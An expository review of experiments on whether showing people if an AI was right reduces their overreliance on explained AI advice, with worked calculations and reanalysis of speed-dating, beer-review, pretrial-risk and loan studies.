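# Does seeing whether the AI was right reduce overreliance on explained AI advice?

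## The question and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Many systems now explain their recommendations, and designers hoped the explanations would help people notice mistakes. But experiments have often found that people who see explanations accept more of the advice, including wrong advice. Seeing whether the AI was right after each case might reduce this overreliance, because people could learn how much to trust its explanations.

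*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people were paid to classify fifty beer reviews as positive or negative. Each review came with an AI's recommendation, and coloured highlights marked the words that weighed most in the AI's prediction. After each answer, participants learned immediately whether they were correct. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so each participant saw 42 correct recommendations and eight wrong ones. The question is whether the highlights make people as much more likely to accept the eighth wrong recommendation as they did the first.

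Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right (book reviews were a partial exception). They used a small language model of the time, but newer systems produce much the same pattern. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with an AI's help. A paragraph of reasons raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Agreement with wrong answers was so high because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.) Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from GPT-5.1. Written reasons raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate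 for wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could be chance, but the experiment gave no sign that reasons helped people spot the errors. Participants in these newer experiments were not told whether the AI had been right.

### What counts as an explanation, and what counts as feedback

AI advice is a recommendation or estimate from an AI system to a person who makes the final decision. Advice without a reason is called a bare recommendation. Advice with only a confidence score also counts as bare, because the score gives the system's level of confidence but not the reason for it.

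The explanations in these studies take several forms. For text, the most common is highlighted words. For numerical data, researchers tend to use feature charts. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date, and showed some of them bar charts of the variables that influenced the AI's predictions, either across all couples or for the couple being judged. Written reasons range from a sentence or two to a paragraph. The loosest form is a conversation in which the user can question the system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let participants chat for up to five minutes with a language model that argued for one answer to a reasoning question.

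Highlights and charts at least try to describe what drove the model's output, but written reasons often don't. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* chose an answer, right or wrong, and asked ChatGPT why it was correct, so the explanation was an argument for a conclusion ChatGPT had been given. A conversation adds persuasion, because the model can respond to the user's doubts. Users therefore learn something about a model's inner workings when they learn to distrust highlights, but something about arguments when they learn to distrust a fluent paragraph.

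Outcome feedback means showing the user the correct answer, or what actually happened, after the decision. In a choice between two options, this also reveals whether the AI was right. It differs from a statement such as "this system is 84% accurate", which gives the AI's overall accuracy but doesn't show whether it was right in a particular case. The AI's track record is its history of right and wrong advice in the cases a user has already seen. In these experiments, users can see that record only if they get feedback.

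It is harder to tell whether a forecast was right. If the AI puts the chance of a second date at 70% and the couple never meet again, the AI was not exactly wrong. A lower number would have been closer, but a user needs to see the outcomes of many such forecasts to judge whether 70% was sensible.

### Three changes that look alike

Feedback could change people's behavior in several ways. After fifty rounds, they may accept less AI advice of every kind, which is a fall in overall reliance. The explanation effect, which is the difference in acceptance between advice with an explanation and the same advice without one, may shrink. Or people may discriminate better, meaning that the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong advice widens.

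Any of these can happen without the other two. The numbers below are invented. They give the percentage of recommendations that people accept, assuming the AI is right half the time and half the participants see explanations.

| | Right advice, bare | Right advice, explained | Wrong advice, bare | Wrong advice, explained | Overall acceptance | Explanation effect | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
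| Early trials | 70 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 10 | 20 |
| Late trials, if only overall reliance falls | 50 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 10 | 20 |
| Late trials, if only the explanation effect shrinks | 75 | 75 | 55 | 55 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Late trials, if only discrimination improves | 80 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 10 | 40 |

In the column for wrong advice with an explanation, acceptance starts at 60% and drops in every late row, to 40%, 55% and 50%. A researcher who reported only that column could claim in each case that feedback had reduced overreliance among people who saw explanations. The largest drop, to 40%, is in the row where people became warier of all advice, and explanations there still add ten points to the acceptance of wrong advice, as they did at the start. In the row where the explanation effect disappears, acceptance falls by five points in the group with explanations and rises by five in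 the group without them, so the two groups together accept as much wrong advice as before.

Becoming warier of all AI advice can also reduce accuracy, depending on how often the AI is right. In a choice between two answers, a person is correct either by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice. If the AI is right in three cases out of four and the person's acceptance rate falls by 20 percentage points for right and wrong advice alike, overall accuracy drops by 15 points from rejecting more right advice (three quarters of 20) and rises by 5 points from rejecting more wrong advice, for a net loss of 10 points.

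The same arithmetic works in the other direction, so accuracy is a poor guide to how well people tell right advice from wrong. The AI in the used-car experiment was right on 75% of the listings. With explanations, participants followed right advice 4.7 points more often, which added about 3.5 points of accuracy, and wrong advice 2.3 points more often, which subtracted about 0.6. The difference is the 2.9-point gain that Mishra and colleagues report for explanations. Participants did better because they agreed more with a system that was usually right. The same shift would have hurt them if the AI had been less accurate than they were.

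### The measures

The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a user follows. Someone who follows five of eight wrong recommendations has an overreliance of 62.5%. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found some version of this measure in 13 of them. They also found measures that ignore correctness, such as the agreement fraction (how often the final answer matches the AI's) and the switch fraction (how often people change their answer after seeing the advice). Both can show a fall in overall reliance, but they can't show how well people distinguish right advice from wrong unless the researcher splits the results by whether the AI was right.

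Even the plain measure has a weakness. A person may give the same wrong answer as the AI without having been swayed at all. To get around this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer first, then show the advice, then let them answer again. Only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ can reveal reliance, because when the two agree nobody can tell whose judgement the person followed. That leaves two ratios:

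Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person switches to right advice) ÷ (cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person resists wrong advice) ÷ (cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong)

Schemmer and colleagues use the word overreliance only for failures on the lower ratio, where someone gives up a right answer for a wrong one. For example, the user who followed five of eight wrong recommendations might have already picked the same wrong answer in three of the eight cases and kept it. In the other five, the user might have started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one twice. The plain measure would still be 62.5%, while the narrower one would be two out of five, or 40%.

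The distinction matters when people get feedback, because the correct answer teaches them about the task as well as the AI. A user who gets better at reading beer reviews will give fewer wrong first answers and so agree with fewer of the AI's mistakes, even if they treat its advice the same way as before. The plain measure would show this as a drop in overreliance. Switching after disagreement better reflects what people have learned about the AI.

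When the answer is a number, researchers usually turn to the weight of advice, which says how far a person moves from an initial estimate towards the AI's:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

If a participant first gives a couple a 40% chance of a second date, sees that the AI says 80%, and settles on 50%, they have moved 10 points across a 40-point gap, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means no movement, 0.5 means an even split, and 1 means full adoption. A value below 0 means the person moved away from the AI's estimate, and a value above 1 means they went past it. The ratio becomes unstable when the participant's first estimate is close to the AI's, so Ahn and colleagues dropped cases in which the two were less than 15 percentage points apart.

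The weight of advice does not take into account whether the advice was correct. Ahn and colleagues chose it partly to separate people's behaviour from the AI's accuracy. But this means a rise in the weight of advice could be good or bad, so a study that reports only this measure cannot measure overreliance as defined above. Its average is also ambiguous. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that experiments on advice-taking typically find a mean of about 0.3. That could mean that everyone shifts 30% of the way towards the advice, or that three people in ten adopt it completely and the other seven ignore it.

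### Why averages cannot show decay, and what could

Suppose that over fifty trials, people who see explanations accept wrong advice 10 percentage points more often on average than people who do not. The gap may have stayed at 10 points, fallen steadily from 20 to zero, or grown from zero to 20. Only the second is decay, in which case feedback seems to have worked completely by the end. Bansal and colleagues showed participants the right answer every time, but they report averages over all fifty reviews, which don't show whether the gap changed. Few others have looked at how reliance develops over time, which Raees and Papangelis single out as a neglected subject.

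Comparing early and late trials helps, but if everyone gets feedback, the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. Over fifty reviews, people also get tired, get used to the highlights and stop reading them, or get quicker at the task. Any of these could shrink the explanation effect on its own, so a study also needs a group that reviews the same cases without feedback to show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

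The ideal test therefore assigns people at random to one of four groups: explained or bare advice, each with or without outcome feedback. It records the acceptance of wrong advice trial by trial. Write E for the explanation effect on wrong advice. The quantity of interest is then

(early E − late E, with feedback) − (early E − late E, without feedback)

If E falls from 15 points to 5 with feedback, and from 15 to 12 without it, feedback accounts for 7 points of the decay. The statistical test for this is an interaction between explanation, feedback and trial, which checks whether the effect of one factor depends on the others. Doing the same calculation for right advice would help show what people have learned. If E shrinks for both right and wrong advice, they have learned to discount the AI's reasons in general. If it shrinks only for wrong advice, they have learned to tell good reasons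 from bad ones.

Such a test needs wrong recommendations throughout the run, in a different random order for each person. Otherwise, a few hard cases near the end could be mistaken for a change in the user. It also needs many people to produce a usable curve, because with eight wrong recommendations per person, a single decision moves that person's overreliance by 12.5 points. With 240 participants, the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect a 3.7-point difference in accuracy between people with and without explanations. In a four-group design of that size, a difference between two such differences would have to reach about 7.4 points, because its margin of error is twice as large. The threshold would be higher still for a change in overreliance, which is measured only on the quarter of trials where the AI was wrong, divided into early and late.

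No experiment described so far meets the whole specification. Ahn and colleagues crossed explanations with feedback over ten scored cases, but measured the weight of advice. Jones and colleagues came closest, with an experiment in which 420 students worked through five cases. It crossed the type of help (a conversation or a one-line hint) with feedback (given or not), and also varied whether the adviser had been right or wrong before the fifth case. The main comparison uses that case, where the adviser was always wrong.

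## What outcome feedback could teach a user in principle

We can judge how well real people use feedback by comparing them with an ideal learner, who draws every conclusion the evidence supports. Suppose such a learner works through the fifty beer reviews from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues and sees the right answer after each one. They could learn how often the AI is wrong, whether to side with it when they disagree, and which of its explanations to distrust. Fifty cases are plenty for estimating the error rate but usually too few for learning which explanations to distrust, which is the knowledge that would let people reject more bad advice without also rejecting good advice.

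### How often the AI is wrong

Take a user who expects the AI to be right nine times out of ten, and who holds this expectation about as firmly as if they had already watched it get nine cases right and one wrong. Updating then just means adding the new cases to the imagined ones. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use this rule as their benchmark for a rational user:

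Estimated accuracy = (S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Here p is the accuracy the user expected at the start, S is the number of observed cases that expectation counts for, and c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the user has since seen. If p is 90% and S is 10, then after 42 correct and eight wrong answers the estimate is (9 + 42) ÷ (10 + 50), or 85%.

The user's estimate therefore drops by five points, which brings it close to the AI's true accuracy of 84%. Most of the drop comes early, because the starting expectation has half the weight in the estimate after ten cases and a sixth after fifty. If errors arrive at their average rate, the first ten cases close half the gap between the starting expectation and the true accuracy.

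Five points is little reason to rely less on the AI, and some users should rely on it more. A user who first expected 65% accuracy, and held that expectation just as firmly, would end up expecting 81%.

People who get no feedback can still watch how often the AI agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) give the agreement rate for two judges who choose between two options and whose errors are independent:

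Agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Without help, participants in the beer experiment got 82% of the reviews right, while the AI got 84% right. If a user and the AI made mistakes independently, they would agree about 72% of the time. A user who mistook agreement for accuracy would then underrate the AI by 12 points, and feedback would raise their trust. But if the AI only made mistakes on reviews that the user also got wrong, they would agree 98% of the time, and the AI would look almost perfect until feedback revealed the shared errors. Explanations can also make agreement misleading. If a user accepts the AI's answer because of its explanation before forming their own view, their agreement is no longer evidence that the AI is right.

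When errors are independent, agreement can work quite well. Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two boxes held more dots, with help from four simulated advisers who were right either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants trusted the accurate advisers more, and feedback made no reliable difference to this. (With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.)

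### What to do when the AI disagrees

Knowing that the AI is right 84% of the time doesn't tell a user what to do when it contradicts them, because the AI is wrong more often in disagreements than in general. With two options and independent errors, there are two ways to disagree:

- The AI is right and the user is wrong: 0.84 × 0.18 = 0.151
- The AI is wrong and the user is right: 0.16 × 0.82 = 0.131

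The AI is therefore right in 0.151 ÷ (0.151 + 0.131) of disagreements, or about 53.5%. In fifty reviews the two would disagree about 14 times, and the AI would win by roughly one review. The result changes quickly with the AI's accuracy. For the same user:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 50 cases | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 | 25% |
| 70% | 19 | 34% |
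| 84% | 14 | 53.5% |
| 90% | 12 | 66% |
| 95% | 11 | 81% |

If users can't tell one disagreement with the AI from another, their best policy is to always follow it if it is more accurate than they are, and never if it is less accurate. A user who always follows the 84%-accurate AI accepts all of its wrong recommendations, so their overreliance is 100%. A user who ignores it matches only 18% of its mistakes, by accident, but is just two points less accurate (82% against 84%). Users can't learn from fifty cases which policy is better, because an accuracy estimate of 85% from so few cases is compatible with anything from about 75% to 93%.

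Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found something similar in real data. They measured reliance only when the person and the AI disagreed, and separated the accuracy people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from the accuracy they lose by following it in the wrong cases. They applied this to another task from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, a set of law-school admission questions on which the AI and unassisted people were about equally accurate. Participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their accuracy very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases.

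The user's own confidence can help them decide when to follow the AI. If the user is 95% sure of an answer and the AI disagrees, the same calculation gives the AI a 22% chance of being right. If the user is 60% sure, the AI's chance is 78%. An ideal user would therefore lower their confidence in their own answer by 17 points in the first case and 38 in the second.

People seem to do the reverse. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, and then to revise their estimate after seeing an AI's answer. They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident view, and less when they had been unsure. Some of this may be sensible, if people know their confident guesses are often wrong. The pattern also appeared among participants who were told how accurate the AI was, so knowing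 the error rate doesn't seem to be enough to correct it.

### Which explanations to distrust

Explanations might also help users spot wrong recommendations, if bad advice tends to come with worse reasons. As an invented example, suppose the explanations look weak, perhaps because the highlights fall on irrelevant words, for half of the eight wrong recommendations and a fifth of the 42 right ones. That makes four wrong and 8.4 right, so advice with a weak-looking explanation is right 8.4 ÷ 12.4 of the time, or about two times in three.

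That is still a decent record, but it is worse than the user's own 82%. The remaining advice is right 89% of the time. So the user should follow the AI except when its explanation looks weak, and should otherwise trust their own judgement:

| Policy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 100% | 84% |
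| Follow it unless the explanation looks weak | 96% | 59% | 87.5% |

Compared with always following the AI, the last policy avoids two fifths of the overreliance and gives up almost no good advice. But it is hard to learn, because the user sees only about 12 weak-looking explanations in fifty reviews. If they start by expecting advice with these explanations to be right nine times out of ten, with the same firmness as before, then eight right and four wrong recommendations bring the estimate down to 17 ÷ 22, or 77%, just low enough to prefer their own judgement. With one error fewer, the estimate would be 18 ÷ 22, or 82%, which is a tie, so a single review can decide whether the user learns the policy.

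Chance also produces false patterns. If weak-looking explanations had nothing to do with errors, a user would see four or more errors in 12 cases with weak-looking explanations about 11% of the time. Nobody tells the user to watch for weakness, so they might also consider the explanation's length, its tone or the number of highlighted words. If they checked ten features unrelated to errors or to each other, and each appeared in 12 cases, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one would show four or more errors.

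Rarer errors make the task harder still. An AI that is right 96% of the time makes two mistakes in fifty reviews, and only one would come with a weak-looking explanation. The user would need about 200 reviews, rather than fifty, to see four such errors. The lesson would also be less useful, because advice with a weak-looking explanation would still be right nine times out of ten. The user is less accurate than that, so they would do better on average by following even this advice.

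The beer experiment contained a real and much clearer sign of this kind. In one version, the AI highlighted words for both sentiments when its confidence was below a threshold, and for only one sentiment otherwise. Two-sided highlights appeared with seven of the AI's eight errors and 18 of its 42 correct answers, so advice with them was right 72% of the time, compared with 96% for advice with one-sided highlights. But the confidence score on the screen already contained this information, and participants without explanations saw the score too.

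Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal decision-maker never needs an explanation. The system computes the explanation from the case and its own prediction, so the explanation adds no information for someone who has both and knows how they relate to the truth. Real users don't fully know that relationship, and an explanation may help them notice something they missed. But to judge an explanation, they need some idea of how the AI's reasons relate to right answers, and feedback is one way to get it.

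How much users could learn from feedback depends on the task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed the beer reviews and found that the explanations held almost no information beyond what was already in the decisions people made without them. More feedback on that task would therefore teach people little about using the explanations, however carefully they studied it. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlights and similar examples held roughly a quarter to two fifths of the useful information that people were missing.

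### How people update their trust from case to case

Real people adjust their estimates in the same direction as the ideal learner, but by less. Biswas and colleagues analysed data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten cases of each. After every case, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then rated how likely it was to be right in future. On average, the ratings moved about half as far as the formula implies. At that rate, the user who started at 90% would end at about 87.5% instead of 85%.

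The average combines two different responses. In 67.3% of cases participants didn't change their rating, and when they did, they changed it by nearly as much as the formula implies. They were more likely to change it when the outcome was far from what they had expected. Participants who left a rating unchanged may still have learned something, since people round their answers and may not bother to report a small change. But those who never changed a rating ended up further from the AI's true accuracy than those who did.

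*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the original report of the experiment, found that people delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate. Their confidence in themselves did not predict delegation once the analysis controlled for that belief, although the two matter equally in the disagreement calculation. Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next, so users may arrive with expectations formed on quite different work.

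In some models of trust, successes and failures can count differently. *Learning to Lie* (2025) extends a model by Guo and Yang in which trust depends on weighted counts of successes and failures, starting from one imagined success and one imagined failure. With equal weights, 42 successes and eight failures give an average trust of 43 ÷ 52, or 83%. If each failure counts double, average trust is 43 ÷ 60, or 72%. A user who weighted failures this way would begin to overrule an AI slightly better than they are, and their overreliance would fall even though they had learned nothing about which advice was wrong.

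A model by Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, comes closer to the question about explanations, because it separates trust in general from sensitivity to a cue. The cue is the AI's confidence score:

Log-odds that the AI is right, as the user sees it = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong, so a 50% chance has log-odds of zero. The baseline b raises or lowers trust in all advice, so it controls overall reliance. The weight w sets how much trust depends on the cue, so it controls discrimination. After each outcome, the user adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference between what happened and what they expected.

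For example, if b = 0.6 and w = 0.69, close to the starting averages that Li and Steyvers estimated, and the learning rate is 0.2, a user gives the AI an 89% chance of being right when it states 90% confidence. If the AI is wrong, b falls to 0.42 and w to 0.30, and the user gives it only a 75% chance the next time it states 90% confidence. If the AI is right, that chance rises only to 90%. A single error by a trusted AI can therefore strongly affect the next few decisions, whereas the ideal learner who has already seen fifty cases would lower their estimate by less than two points.

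Li and Steyvers tested the model on 200 people, who judged whether an AI was right in each of fifty trials. The task was impossible for participants to do, so they could rely only on the AI's confidence score. When high confidence meant high accuracy, they accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones in the first ten trials, and 90% and 18% in the last ten. People can therefore get much better at telling right answers from wrong ones within fifty trials.

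But the conditions were unusually favourable. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors instead of eight. The score was also very informative. An ideal observer could have used it to judge 97% of the answers correctly, compared with only 65% for the weak-looking explanations in the invented example, if the AI made the same number of errors. In a version where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the rule. Users face a similar difficulty when they have to learn that a convincing explanation may be a bad sign.

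### What later experiments should find

If these calculations are roughly right, feedback should change overall reliance within the first ten or twenty cases. Reliance should fall if people started out too trusting or if the AI is worse than they are, and rise if they underrated a good AI. Their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice should improve slowly or not at all, unless errors are common and have some visible sign. An early improvement in this ability might only mean that people had got better at the task itself.

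Whether feedback shrinks the explanation effect depends on why explanations raise acceptance. People may take them as a sign that the AI is competent. In that case, users who see explanations start with higher expectations of the same AI than users who don't, and feedback should bring those expectations closer together. Suppose one group expects 90% accuracy and the other 80%, each as firmly as if they had already seen ten cases. The gap halves after ten reviews, and after fifty the estimates are 85% and 83%. The explanation effect should then fade quickly for both correct and incorrect advice.

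But an explanation can also change how the user sees the case itself. A user may know that the AI is wrong on 16% of reviews and still find its argument about a particular review convincing. To resist it, they would have to learn that finding an argument convincing is a poor sign that it is right. With an accurate AI, they will mostly see the opposite in the feedback, because most of the arguments that convince them lead to right answers. This effect should still be present at the fiftieth review and last longest with the most accurate systems.

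## Experiments that vary explanations and feedback separately

Researchers have to vary explanations and feedback separately to find out whether feedback makes the effect of explanations fade. Ahn and colleagues did this in their speed-dating study and found no sign that feedback changed the effect of explanations, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out that feedback removed most or all of it.

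### The speed-dating experiments

Ahn and colleagues ran the same experiment twice, with 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific (two websites that pay people to do online tasks). Participants first estimated, without help, the chance that each of 12 couples would have a second date. The first two couples were for practice. For each couple, participants saw the two people's ages, how they had rated each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and how well their interests matched. Participants then went through the same couples again, this time with the AI's estimates, and could revise their own.

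During this second pass, some participants saw only the AI's estimate. Others also saw one of the two bar charts, either for all couples or for the couple in question. Within each of these three conditions, some people got feedback after every final estimate and others did not, making six groups. On Mechanical Turk, the feedback also showed the user's and the AI's scores side by side. In one example, the couple matched, so the user's estimate of 51% scored 0.76 and the AI's 72% scored 0.92.

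The AI classified about 79% of new couples correctly, and its estimates were better on average than the participants' own. Participants gave all their initial estimates before they saw any advice or outcomes, so feedback could not change the baseline from which the researchers measured movement.

Feedback made people rely on the AI more, raising the weight of advice by about 0.30 standard deviations on Mechanical Turk (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.44) and 0.27 on Prolific (0.10 to 0.44). The standard deviation here is the typical spread in the weight of advice for the same couple. Charts raised the weight of advice by only 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations. Only one of the four chart effects was clearly above zero, and it no longer was when the researchers changed their rule for dropping cases in which the first estimate was already close to the AI's.

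An ideal learner who had underrated a good AI would also come to rely on it more. But if people in this study moved further towards all of the AI's estimates, including the bad ones, feedback may have increased overreliance.

### What the missing interaction can exclude

Ahn and colleagues predicted that feedback would have the most effect on people who saw no explanation. This negative interaction would also mean that explanations have less effect on people who get feedback. They found no significant interaction in either experiment. We can judge what that result rules out by considering how large the interaction would have to be for feedback to cancel the explanation effect completely. If a chart raises the weight of advice by 0.15 without feedback, the interaction would have to be −0.15.

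This comparison works only if the published chart effects are for people without feedback, rather than averages over people with and without it. The paper doesn't state which they are, but the widths of the confidence intervals suggest they are for people without feedback. Such an effect compares two groups, while the interaction compares two differences and so involves four groups. With groups of equal size, the interaction's interval should be 1.41 times as wide as the effect's. If the published effects were averages, it would be twice as wide. The actual ratios are between 1.41 and 1.43.

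The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the sum of the chart effect and the interaction, and its intervals assume groups of equal size.

| Experiment and chart | Chart effect without feedback | Interaction | Chart effect with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, all couples | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | −0.04 (−0.24 to 0.16) | 0.11 (−0.03 to 0.25) |
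| Mechanical Turk, this couple | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.03 (−0.17 to 0.23) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.30) |
| Prolific, all couples | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) | −0.05 (−0.29 to 0.19) | 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.21) |
| Prolific, this couple | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) | −0.16 (−0.39 to 0.08) | −0.02 (−0.19 to 0.15) |

All four intervals for the interaction include the value at which feedback would cancel the chart effect, and three also include the value at which feedback would double it. So the failure to find an interaction is compatible with feedback removing the chart effect, leaving it unchanged or making it much stronger.

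The last column is a more direct test because it shows the chart's effect among people who got feedback. On Mechanical Turk, the chart for the individual couple still had an effect, so feedback probably didn't cancel it there. On Prolific, the same chart had almost no effect on people who got feedback.

Combining the two experiments narrows the intervals, but not enough to establish whether feedback weakens the explanation effect. Ahn and colleagues give combined results for three other versions of the rule for dropping cases. The chart effects range from 0.05 to 0.15 without feedback and, after adding the interactions, from −0.01 to 0.10 with feedback. None of the effects with feedback is distinguishable from zero. All six estimates are lower with feedback, but they reuse the same data, so they are at most a hint that feedback weakens the effect.

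The experiments were too small to answer this question, even with 1,511 people between them. Based on the width of its intervals, the Mechanical Turk experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction between explanations and feedback only if it was about 0.28 standard deviations or larger. That is twice the size of the chart effects, so feedback would have had to reverse them, making charts reduce people's reliance on the AI as much as they had increased it. An experiment would need more than 3,000 people to have the same chance of detecting that feedback cancelled the chart effects completely.

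A gradual decline would be even harder to detect. If the explanation effect fell steadily from full strength at the first couple to nothing at the tenth, its average over the ten couples would drop only by half, and the experiment would need about 13,000 people to detect that drop from the averages. Comparing early and late couples would be a better test, but Ahn and colleagues split their analysis of changes over time only by feedback, not by explanation.

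The data are more informative about whether explanations make feedback useless. Feedback had about twice the effect of the charts, so the interaction would have to be about −0.30 to cancel it. The intervals in the combined results go no lower than −0.22, so feedback also raised reliance among people who saw charts.

### More extreme estimates

Feedback moved participants closer to the AI's estimate, but it also made them go past it or move away from it more often. They went past the estimate in 21.3% of cases with feedback and 8.5% without, and moved away from it in 6.6% of cases with feedback and 3.2% without.

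Going past the AI's estimate inflates the weight of advice. If someone starts at 50%, sees an AI estimate of 75% and answers 100%, their weight of advice is 2. They have used the estimate as a hint about which end of the scale to choose, rather than adopting it. If the weight of advice were 1.5 instead of 0.5 in the extra 13% of cases where people went past the AI's estimate, the average would rise by 0.13 even if nothing else changed. Some of the apparent growth in trust may therefore be a growing tendency to give extreme answers.

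The feedback probably encourages this. A couple either wants a second date or doesn't, so after every case people see that an answer of 0% or 100% would have scored best.

Whether extreme answers count as an improvement depends on how the researcher scores them. Suppose that the AI gives a couple a 76% chance, and that this is exactly right. The table compares repeating that estimate with answering 100%:

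| Answer | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ahn and colleagues mainly report absolute error, the distance between a participant's answer and the outcome (1 for a match, 0 otherwise). Feedback reduced it on Mechanical Turk and, less clearly, on Prolific. But they paid participants according to squared error, on which feedback had no detectable effect in either experiment. Participants minimize their expected squared error by reporting the probability they believe, but they can lower their expected absolute error by giving a more extreme answer. Absolute error fell most when the weight of advice was around 2, meaning that participants moved their answers twice as far as needed to match the AI's forecast. This is to be expected, since going past a forecast that usually leans the right way tends to reduce absolute error.

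People who got feedback also reacted to single bad experiences. If they had moved towards the AI's estimate and it turned out to be worse than their own first one, they relied on the AI less for the next couple, and their error on that couple was larger. People without feedback showed no such drop in reliance. The couples came in random order, so a bad estimate for one couple was almost no help in predicting the quality of the next. Participants who pulled back were therefore relying on the AI less overall, without getting better at telling its good estimates from its bad ones. This made them less accurate because the AI was usually better than they were. Their reaction resembles the strong response to a single error in Li and Steyvers's model.

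None of these results measures overreliance, but Ahn and colleagues defend measuring the weight of advice instead. They argue that even when an AI is 90% accurate, there is little sign of which 10% of its predictions will be wrong, so users can't realistically be expected to reject only those. They add that following the AI completely may be the sensible goal when it is much better than people.

That is a reasonable argument for forecasts that depend so much on chance, but it doesn't settle whether the charts pulled people towards estimates on the wrong side of 50%. Reanalysing the data would help only a little. At 79% accuracy, about two of the ten couples would have such estimates. Everyone saw the same ten couples, so the result would depend heavily on what was unusual about those two.

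### Explanations and feedback in separate groups

Feedback also pushed people toward extreme answers in an earlier experiment, but it made them follow the algorithm's predictions less closely. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had 1,156 people estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss a court date. Another 732 estimated the risk that a borrower would default on a loan. Each participant judged forty people on a scale from 0% to 100%, in ten-point steps.

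One group worked alone. Others saw an algorithm's prediction by itself, with a list of the features that had pushed it up or down, or with the outcome revealed after each case. No group got both the list and the outcomes.

Green and Chen scored each answer as 1 minus its squared error, so higher is better:

| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with the prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
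| People with the prediction and feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Feedback eliminated nearly all of the algorithm's benefit in the pretrial task and about half of it in the loan task. Explanations did not reliably change accuracy in either task.

The harm from feedback appeared almost immediately. In the pretrial task, 42.9% of people in the feedback group gave the same answer as the algorithm in the first case, before they had seen any outcome, compared with an average of 26.4% over the other 39 cases. Answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common after the first case in the pretrial task and 2.8 times as common in the loan task. A single outcome is very little evidence of an algorithm's accuracy, so people can't have learned so quickly that it was unreliable. Green and Chen suggest that participants began to treat their predictions as yes-or-no answers because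 the outcomes were yes or no.

Part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about whether feedback increases reliance may come from how they measure reliance. Suppose a user first puts a defendant's risk at 50%, sees the algorithm's estimate of 30%, and answers 0%. The weight of advice is 2.5, which counts as very heavy reliance, but by the rate of matching answers, the user has not followed the algorithm at all. A habit of giving extreme answers would therefore look like growing trust in the speed-dating experiments and falling trust in this one.

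Green and Chen also tested something close to discrimination, namely whether the algorithm influenced people more when its prediction was better. In the pretrial task, it influenced them less when its prediction was better, whether they saw the bare prediction, an explanation or feedback on outcomes. In the loan task, its influence was unrelated to the quality of the prediction for people who saw the bare prediction or feedback, but people who saw explanations relied more on the better predictions. This was the only positive result in ten tests (five ways of presenting the algorithm, in two tasks). If people had no such ability, there would still be about a 6% chance of at least one result this strong in ten independent tests.

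The test was also hard. A 30% prediction scores 0.91 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.51 if not, so one prediction often scores better than another only by luck. To rely on the algorithm more in the right cases, participants would have had to foresee what it had missed, using short profiles that contained little information about the outcome.

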